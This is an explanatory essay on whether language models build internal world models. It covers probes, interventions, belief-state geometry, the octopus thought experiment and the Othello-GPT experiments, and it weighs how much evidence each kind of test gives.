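# Do language models reason about an approximation of the real world? How to judge what an opaque network represents

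## What is being asked, and what tools there are to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is in effect one very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers disagree about what the trained network contains. Some think it contains only an enormous number of word associations and rules of thumb. Others think it cannot get good at predicting text about cities, chess games and falling objects without containing some approximation of those things.

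In 2026 Mint, an Indian business newspaper, compared two well-known positions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a large language model learns "a world model" through training, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls such models "wordsmiths in the dark". In a 2022 survey that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

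What a network represents matters in practice because it affects how the network behaves in situations nobody tested. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those it was trained on, but its developers noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because malignant lesions in the training data more often had a ruler beside them. The network was using a heuristic, a local rule that gives right answers in many cases without tracking the state of the thing in question. This rule can fail when a harmless mole is photographed next to a ruler.

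### How a language model works

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, which lets the stack compute more than a weighted sum. Most leading models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each position in the text draw on earlier positions, by amounts that the network computes anew for every input. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software writes by picking one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the calculation again.

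This is enough to give any text at all a probability, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out. The probability of the whole is the product of the next-token probabilities:

p(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₀, x₁ and so on are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given".

The weights start out random. During training, software runs the network on a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have increased that probability. It then adjusts all the weights by a tiny amount and repeats the process on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds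 of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Nobody programs in the location of Paris or a law of motion at any stage, so whatever the network has of either comes from these changes to its weights.

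The weights stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute while processing an input, so they change with each input. A representation here means a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the network uses because it carries that information.

People who have the model can see all of these numbers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with every stage of training, every saved intermediate version and all the training data. Anyone with the hardware can trace all the arithmetic behind a given answer. They could see, for example, that an activation in a middle layer was 0.83 and which multiplications produced it. But they wouldn't find an explanation of what that activation is for, because nobody chose its purpose. It might have to do with geography,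 grammar or something we have no ordinary word for.

Networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size and partly because of how they can store features. Suppose the activations at some layer consist of 4,000 numbers. If each number stood for one feature, such as "this text is in French", the layer could hold 4,000 features, and a person could label them one by one. But a network can also give each feature a direction in the 4,000-dimensional space, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers. At most 4,000 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be nearly so. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference when overlapping features are active together. Researchers call this superposition. Where it occurs, labelling individual numbers doesn't identify the features, because each number takes part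 in many of them.

### From Craik to machine learning

The idea of an internal model of the world comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) broke prediction into three steps: translate an outside process into symbols, work on the symbols until they yield other symbols, then translate those back into events. An engineer does this when calculating whether a bridge will bear a train. In Craik's view, a machine like Lord Kelvin's tide predictor does it too. The predictor is an assembly of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of various frequencies. The sum rises and falls as the water does at a given place, even though the machine looks nothing like the sea.

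For Craik, such a machine is a model because it has a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He hypothesized that brains work in the same way. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives before it commits to one, and react to dangers before they arrive. Craik also insisted that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. An internal model can therefore be wrong in places and still be a model, which is why "approximation" is the right word for what people hope to find, or doubt they will find, in a neural network.

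Someone who found Kelvin's machine in an attic could measure every pulley and still not know that it had anything to do with tides. Researchers who study language models are in roughly that position.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces how AI researchers took up Craik's idea, dropped it and returned to it. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table using a handmade model of the blocks. Handmade models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could learn a model from data. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to compress and predict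 an agent's surroundings, then trained a much smaller one to choose actions with its help.

In such work, engineers decide where the model sits and what it must predict, so nobody needs to ask whether it exists. The same is true of Project Genie, a Google system from 2026 that generates scenes for a user to explore. The claim about language models, by contrast, is that a structure nobody designed has formed inside a network as a by-product of predicting text. Quanta Magazine disagrees and describes today's systems as "bags of heuristics", loose collections of rules that do not form a consistent whole. Its conclusion rests largely on studies of a board game and of a street network, both of which need careful reading.

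### Four claims in one phrase

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report that they have watched heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) likewise complains of the lack of a precise definition, and in October 2026 Zhu still found the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Much of the confusion clears up if one separates four claims, each stronger than the one before:

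1. Readout: information about the world can be read from the network's activations.
2. Use: the network uses that information to produce its output.
3. Structure: what the network uses mirrors the structure of the domain, including how its states change.
4. Transfer: the same internal structure carries over to new tasks.

A heating system can satisfy one of these claims and fail the next. One example is a heater that runs on a timer and has a thermometer glued to its casing. Anyone can read the room's temperature off the device, so the readout claim holds. But the heater doesn't use that reading, since it would run at the same hours without the thermometer. An ordinary thermostat does use the temperature. A metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, and bending the strip by hand can turn on the heating in a warm room. But nothing in the strip corresponds to how fast the room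 warms up or what an open window does, so the thermostat fails on structure.

A more advanced controller might contain an equation for how this room gains and loses heat, and use it to start the boiler at 5:40 so that the room reaches 20 degrees by 7. That equation is structure, though for a very small domain. It transfers if the controller can also use it for other tasks, such as picking the cheapest hours to heat, but not if it works only inside the routine that sets the morning start.

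Theory can't settle the matter without testing. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a theorem that they took to show that any minimal regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates. Li and colleagues credit the theorem with inspiring them and many others, but think it has little direct use for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Structure also comes in degrees. Mitchell describes a ladder that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, using the solar system as an example. At the bottom is a lookup table, a list of memorised answers to fixed questions. A map of the planets shows which one is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where Mercury will be relative to Earth tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can predict how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A network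 may therefore have a world model by the standard of one rung but not the next.

Li and colleagues turn the readout and use claims into something one can test. Cut the network in two at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns an input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns activations into output. The input comes from some state of the world, w, by way of an observation process α: somebody writes a review, or a camera takes a picture. Now pick a simplified description of the world, and let φ(w) be the description that fits state w. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g, typically a weighted sum, for which

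g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

holds to a good approximation. Reading the activations with g then gives the same description as looking at the world directly. The restriction to simple functions does a lot of work here. A sufficiently complicated g could compute the description by itself from almost any scrambled copy of the input, and its success would reveal little about the network.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function computes the same description directly from the input. This is hard to meet because statistics about which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of geography. The world model counts as *emergent* only if the description cannot be read just as simply from the output. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry will carry information about mood, but that information fails this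 condition because the labels already give the mood. The world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way.

Li and colleagues work through the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron in it turned out to track whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron is a very partial model, since it does not determine which character comes next, but the network does use it.

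The definition deliberately does not require any representation of how states change or what actions do, and its inventors call it relatively weak. A network could meet it without containing a working model like an orrery. Good performance alone is not enough, however. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. They expect any world model in a general-purpose system to be local, applying to some kinds of input and not others, and they think many networks probably mix a partial model with heuristics.

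Whether a network is conscious is a separate question, and none of the four claims depends on the answer.

### Three kinds of test

In a behavioural test, the researcher gives the network text, moves or images and looks only at what comes out. Such tests bear most directly on transfer, and indirectly on structure, because a system that tracks how its domain works should cope with situations that its rules of thumb do not cover. Success on familiar inputs is weak evidence, since a lookup table could achieve it too. The informative inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike those the network trained on. Mitchell describes a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout skilfully. When researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed, which would be surprising if it had anything like the concept of a paddle.

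A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they know some quantity, such as the position on a board, record the activations, and fit the probe to predict the quantity from them. They then score the probe's accuracy on inputs it has not seen. The score is evidence only about readout, and even for that it needs a comparison. Probes can recover where places lie or when people lived from the activations of language models, but *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that accurate decoding does not by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, since places in one country share a language, a currency and neighbouring words in text. Probes have other failings, some of which show up in networks with random weights.

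An intervention edits a network's activations while it is running. The researcher deletes a pattern, overwrites it or copies it in from another run, and compares the new output with the old. A good experiment also makes a random edit of the same size, to check that the network isn't simply reacting to damage. Interventions give evidence about use. They can also give evidence about structure if an edit to one part of a represented state changes the output in all the ways that the rules of the domain require, which is why the experiments with the board game Othello were so influential.

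*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied all three kinds of test to networks that are tiny by current standards, with two layers and at most about 138,000 weights. The task was to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting in the basic version. To close a bracket correctly, a network must find the most recent one that is still open. On brackets at least ten positions apart, the networks were right 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, and also how far apart two brackets lay in the nesting. From these results alone, one might conclude that the networks solve the task by keeping count of the depth.

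Sharma and colleagues then deleted the activation directions from which the probe had read the depth, and accuracy on harder versions of the task did not drop. Next they blocked a single attention link, the one from the closing bracket back to its partner, and accuracy fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. The network finds the matching bracket by looking it up, and it can do so without the depth signal that the probe reads.

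This is a very clear, though not perfect, case of readout without demonstrated use. Further edits indicated that the depth and distance signals partly steer the attention link, so "not needed" describes the finding better than "not used". Sharma and colleagues also point out that success in their task depends on one matching token, and that larger models, or tasks that combine several quantities, might show a weaker split between readout and use. When they repeated the experiment with simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject, blocking the equivalent link reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The fourth network, with the same design and task, had apparently learned another solution.

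### Evidence and degrees of belief

Results like these seldom prove or refute a claim, so we need a way to describe partial support. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that a network uses an internal map thinks it probably does, but would be only moderately surprised to be wrong.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a probe would succeed 90 per cent of the time in networks that use a map and 60 per cent of the time in networks that do not. The ratio is 1.5, so a successful probe should only slightly raise our confidence that a network uses a map. A ratio of 20 should raise it a lot, and a ratio of 1 should not change it.

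Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated person gives many statements a 70 per cent probability, about 70 per cent of them are true. We can check calibration only over many judgements, and only if somebody eventually finds out the answers. We rarely find out the answers to questions about the insides of neural networks, so we can easily be badly calibrated for years without noticing.

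Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations. Suppose there are two sealed heating controllers. One contains a metal strip that responds to temperature, and the other contains only a clock set to the hours when rooms are usually cold. Through a month of ordinary weather, both switch on and off at the same times. Another month of similar records wouldn't help us tell which is which, because the records are equally probable under either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1). We could tell them apart by watching them on an unseasonably warm morning or by opening them.

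## What training on next-word prediction does and does not imply

Examining a language model's internals is hard work, and many people have tried to settle the question without doing it. They start from the undisputed fact that developers train the network to predict text. Some conclude that such a network cannot contain a model of the world, and others that a good enough one must. If either argument worked, we could skip the probes and interventions.

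### Why text might not be enough

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument against the view that language models reason about an approximation of the real world. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

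The octopus can pass for B as long as A makes small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" occur in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B tended to praise such messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" to real bears and sticks.

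The argument in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) depends on defining meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding is then getting from e to i. On this view, intents are about things outside language and a text corpus contains only expressions, so adding more text doesn't help.

This is a strong argument about reference, because nothing in the cable signal would let the octopus pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. A world model in the sense of the previous section does not require that ability. Some structure in the octopus could mirror how coconuts, ropes and levers act on one another even if the octopus could never point to a coconut, just as Kelvin's pulleys mirror the tide without being in contact with the water. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn "some reflection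 of meaning" and leave open how much it can contain.

Bender and Koller also made testable predictions. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the prompt "Three plus five equals". It continued with "seven" in one run and "six" in another, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam’s Razor and Bender and Koller’s Octopus*, points out that transformers have since learned to add integers. In his view, Bender and Koller overlooked inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern a learner favours when many patterns fit. Astronomers were once in much the same position as the octopus, because they could watch the lights in the sky but not touch them. A preference for simple theories helped them choose among several that fitted what they saw, and it might help an octopus too.

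I find the astronomy less comforting than that.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that Copernicus's first models fitted the data worse than the best Earth-centred ones, which used circles upon circles. A learner scored only on its predictions would have kept the Earth-centred models. His reply shows that a network could in principle learn about the world from text alone, but it doesn't establish whether networks favour the right sort of simplicity.

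A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which coined the phrase in its title. It described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". As an argument about internal structure, this adds little to the octopus thought experiment. The probabilistic information could be a table of which words follow which, but it could also be a computation that works out where the chess pieces stand and gives illegal moves a low probability.

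*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The same goes for a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, although one answer is fact and the other is fiction. Shanahan concludes that the bare model doesn't know or believe anything. He objects to the word "know", but accepts that the model "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. He also doesn't claim that a system built on a language model could never have beliefs. Describing the model's job as sequence prediction leaves its method open, just as knowing that a device outputs the products of numbers doesn't tell us whether it calculates them or looks them up in a table.

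The website IAI TV gives a flatter denial in its introduction to *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, an essay by the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz. It summarizes his view as being that a language model "stores no facts, no model of the world". Barenholtz knows that researchers have read the coordinates of cities out of language models, but his objection is more general and applies to brains as well. If the input contains enough information to reconstruct the world, he asks, why build a stand-in instead of using the input to drive behaviour directly? This is a good question, and a small example gives one answer.

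### Why good prediction might need a model

Sutskever said on a podcast in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality" that led to that token. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued similarly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote Sutskever's remark in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and call the intuition natural but not formal.

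By 2026 some people were treating the conclusion as established. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) writes that language models "demonstrably" build world-model representations, and also argues formally that every language model is a world model. In the formal argument, the state is the text so far, the action is to add a token, and the next state is the longer text. This makes the claim true by definition, even for a program that picks tokens at random, so the argument can't show what training puts inside a network. For that, Dubois relies on experiments with board games and geography, which have to be judged separately.

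To see what prediction requires, suppose that a woman is either at home or away, and that each evening there is a 90 per cent chance that her state is the same as the evening before. A neighbour records every evening whether her window is lit (L) or dark (D). The window is lit on 80 per cent of evenings when she is at home, and a timer lights it on 20 per cent of evenings when she is away. A predictor is given only this log and has to give a probability for the next letter.

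Let b be the probability that she is home tonight, given the log so far. The probability of an L tonight is then 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b), or 0.2 + 0.6b. With an empty log, b is 0.5. Now suppose that the first letter is an L. The chance that she was home and the window was lit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance that she was away and it was lit is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability that she was home rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. She may have come or gone since, which makes tomorrow's b equal to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Repeating these two steps gives the following values:

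| Log so far | b (probability she is home) | Probability that the next letter is L |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| LL | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| LLL | 0.862 | 0.717 |
| DDL | 0.453 | 0.472 |

The logs LLL and DDL end in the same letter, but the best forecasts after them are far apart. A rule that uses only the last letter would give 0.644 both times. A predictor that gets every forecast right must in effect have b, because b can be calculated from the forecast by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6. Once it has b, it can discard the log. One reason to build a stand-in is that this single number sums up everything that matters for the future in any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible logs of a thousand evenings.

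Shai and colleagues give the general rule. Write the probabilities of the hidden states as a row of numbers, η, called the belief state. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the window, the table for L has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the multiplication gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

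Sometimes the belief state contains more information than the next prediction requires. One of Shai and colleagues' processes repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and the predictor starts reading at an unknown point. After "01", the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the predictor can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 after "01", while after "10" it is 1 three times out of four. To predict that digit well, a predictor that updates as it reads has to distinguish the two cases even though its next prediction is the same in both.

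### Looking for beliefs inside transformers

Experiments can refute this theory. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. For some processes, the reachable points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of such a process. They then calculated the correct belief for each input and fitted weighted sums of the network's 64 activations to those beliefs. The resulting points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

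In a second process, many different beliefs imply the same next-token forecast. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between the next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. (R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.) The network kept distinctions between beliefs that it didn't need to predict the next token. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

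This is good evidence for readout, since a fractal that theory had specified in advance is unlikely to appear by accident. It isn't evidence for use, because Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the beliefs. Optimal prediction also doesn't require a network to store beliefs in this easily readable form. They mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without doing so. The geometry is therefore a finding about what training tends to produce.

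Later work has tried to connect these toy networks to real language models. The toy networks were trained on processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the full belief state would need more numbers than the network has activations, so the network would have to compress it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) worked out how attention changes the ideal updating rule. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests one way a network could compress its beliefs. A transformer that reads the output of several hidden processes at once keeps a separate belief about each, in nearly perpendicular directions.

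Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while software nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every token. Under a hidden rule, the direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea trained a new transformer on the text and probed it for beliefs about the direction. The R² was 0.49, and the probe identified the right direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated.

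The control experiment weakens this result somewhat. A transformer trained on text with the same nudges, but with jumps to any of the other directions, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the direction in recent text, and perhaps only the remaining 0.08 from having learned how the hidden state moves. Jerpelea also found that the network's averages for the eight states matched the order of the ring better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders, which was not true of the control networks.

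The most direct test on real language models is in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of which they had invented for the study. The models received no further training, so they had to learn each process from the prompt. Probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different target belief, and the models' forecasts shifted to those the target implied. Inserting a random belief instead did not produce those forecasts.

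That is evidence that the model uses the belief, which goes beyond showing that a probe can read it out. But probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences without any long-range structure, so part of the high R² does not depend on such structure. The belief also includes the next-token forecast, so the edits may have worked only by changing that forecast. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that the models could predict well. For ordinary prose, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a single group of features for which both prediction and intervention support a belief interpretation, and presents this as preliminary.

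### Near-optimal is not optimal

The argument from prediction applies to perfect predictors, and no language model is one. In the window example, we can measure how much worse predictions get when a predictor ignores b. The usual measure is the average surprise per letter, in bits, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. A rule that uses only the last letter averages 0.939 bits, one that uses the last two averages 0.921, and one that uses the last three averages 0.914. Tracking b perfectly over the whole log gives about 0.91. The three-letter rule is a table with eight entries, and it achieves roughly 95 per cent of the possible improvement without representing whether anybody is home.

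Balcells and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. Their main model's forecasts were typically as accurate as those of an ideal rule using the last three to five letters, so they could not have told from the outputs alone whether the model was tracking beliefs or using such a rule.

Lookup tables are impractical for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering only the last three tokens would need 125 trillion entries. A network has to find something more compact. Tracking hidden states is a good candidate, and so is a large collection of overlapping rules of thumb. The better a network has to predict, the more pressure there is for it to track what lies behind the text, but this doesn't guarantee how far it will get.

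The data also don't determine what the hidden states are states of. Nothing in the neighbour's log shows that it concerns a woman. If the flat were empty and a faulty switch alternated between two timers with the same probabilities, the log would have the same statistics and the same b would give the best forecasts. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data, and their theory identifies only the most economical description.

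Language models learn to predict text that people wrote. To predict a horoscope column, it helps more to model the astrologer than the planets. Football reports and recipes follow the world more closely, so a model of the world is useful for predicting them. Sutskever's "underlying reality" includes both the writers and the world, and the training objective doesn't specify how much of each a network should model. Experiments on places and dates are needed to tell whether a structure found in a network represents the world or only the text. Even when no writer comes between the network and the world, networks can predict orbits accurately using different internal models.

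### A theorem about agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that a world model is necessary, but it argues from how well an agent acts instead of how well it predicts. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state never changes. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, including choices between alternative sequences, and always responds to the same situation and goal in the same way. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, so δ is the largest fraction by which it can fall short.

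Anyone who can put goals to this agent and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 when n is 11, 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Agents that succeed at longer goals must have more accurate information about their environment.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of attempts. The robot wins if it presses button A and the door then opens at most 60 times in 100 attempts, or if it presses button B and the door then opens more than 60 times. A competent robot presses B. If we raise the threshold to 80, it presses A. It switches at a threshold close to 70, so we can estimate from its choices how often the door opens.

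The theorem shows that this information is in the agent's pattern of choices. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the agent using a model to plan. It also doesn't show where in a network such a model would be. They also prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even perfect choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

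In a test with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and, if δ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random.

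None of this covers a network that only predicts text, since it is not pursuing goals in an environment. The result about short-sighted agents doesn't count against such a network either, because a language model outputs probabilities and not just a choice. The theorem is more relevant to language models used as agents. If such an agent reliably performed close to the best possible on a wide range of long tasks in a file system, for example, its choices would have to encode how file systems respond. That condition is demanding, and only tests of the agent can establish that it holds.

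### The object on the table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example, which anyone could test, of something language models could not learn. If you place an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said this is too obvious for any text to explain, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". In a paper from the same year, which Dubois summarises, LeCun contrasts "word models" with "world models" and argues more broadly that predicting tokens cannot produce the structured representations that planning requires.

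GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer the question correctly, and later models answer it easily. LeCun's prediction about what models would output was soon proved wrong. It relied on the weak assumption that text must explain a regularity to convey it. People rarely write that objects move with the tables they sit on, but they do write about waiters wheeling dinner in on a trolley and about coffee spilling when somebody bumps the desk.

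GPT-4 was an imperfect test because it could take images as input, its developers had trained it on more than next-word prediction, and LeCun's example was already online. The larger problem is that a correct answer doesn't require any physics, only the rule that things resting on other things move with them.

Suppose a network with a working model of everyday physics would answer LeCun's question correctly 98 per cent of the time, and one with only rules of thumb 90 per cent of the time. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's view. A wrong answer would have a ratio of 0.2 and would count noticeably against the physics model. Failure on the question LeCun picked would therefore have been much stronger evidence than success is.

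Harder variants would separate the two hypotheses better. Somebody could jerk the table away instead of pushing it slowly, the object could be a marble, or the object could hang from the ceiling on a thread and only just touch the tabletop. The rule of thumb gives the wrong answer in at least the last case, while a model of forces and friction handles all three. Getting hundreds of new variants right would be decent evidence that a network has such structure, and an intervention could then test whether changing the network's representation of friction changes its answer.

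## A network trained on Othello games

In Othello, two players, one using black discs and the other white, take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

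A list of the moves so far shows which squares are full, but not what colour the discs are now, because a disc placed on move 5 may have flipped several times by move 40. The colours determine which moves are legal, so a network that sees only lists of moves would benefit from tracking the board.

### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. Three of them later wrote the definition of a world model given in the first section. Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Each of its 60 tokens stands for one playable square, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

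One version of the network learned from about 140,000 games between people playing to win. Another learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so it had to learn which moves are legal but not which are good. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the one trained on human games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

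Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all. To check, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. On the removed games, this network predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time. This rules out recall of whole games, but the network could still have been following rules of thumb, so they looked inside it.

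Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to read from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, never got their error rate below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

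*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, not the network, computed the board. The control experiment counts against this, since the same kind of probe had an error rate above 25 per cent on the random network. The interventions are stronger evidence against it.

Suppose the disc on E6 is white. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a black disc there and the rest of the board unchanged. The next layer sometimes restored the original colour, so they repeated the edit in each later layer. If the network uses this board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

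After the edit, the network's predictions closely matched the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it predicted. Judged against the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, where the network can't have memorised which moves follow, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

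*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy for the probing result. Something out of sight keeps calling out legal moves in your Othello game, and you then find a grid of two sorts of seeds that matches your board. The interventions correspond to swapping one seed and hearing the calls change to fit. They showed that the network uses the board information that a probe can read out. They also gave some evidence that this information is structured, because changing one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal in several directions at once, and the network's predictions changed to match.

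### Mine and yours

Less than a year after the network's representation of the board was reported to be nonlinear, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear one in the same network by changing the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then identified the state of a square with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent when discs were labelled black or white.

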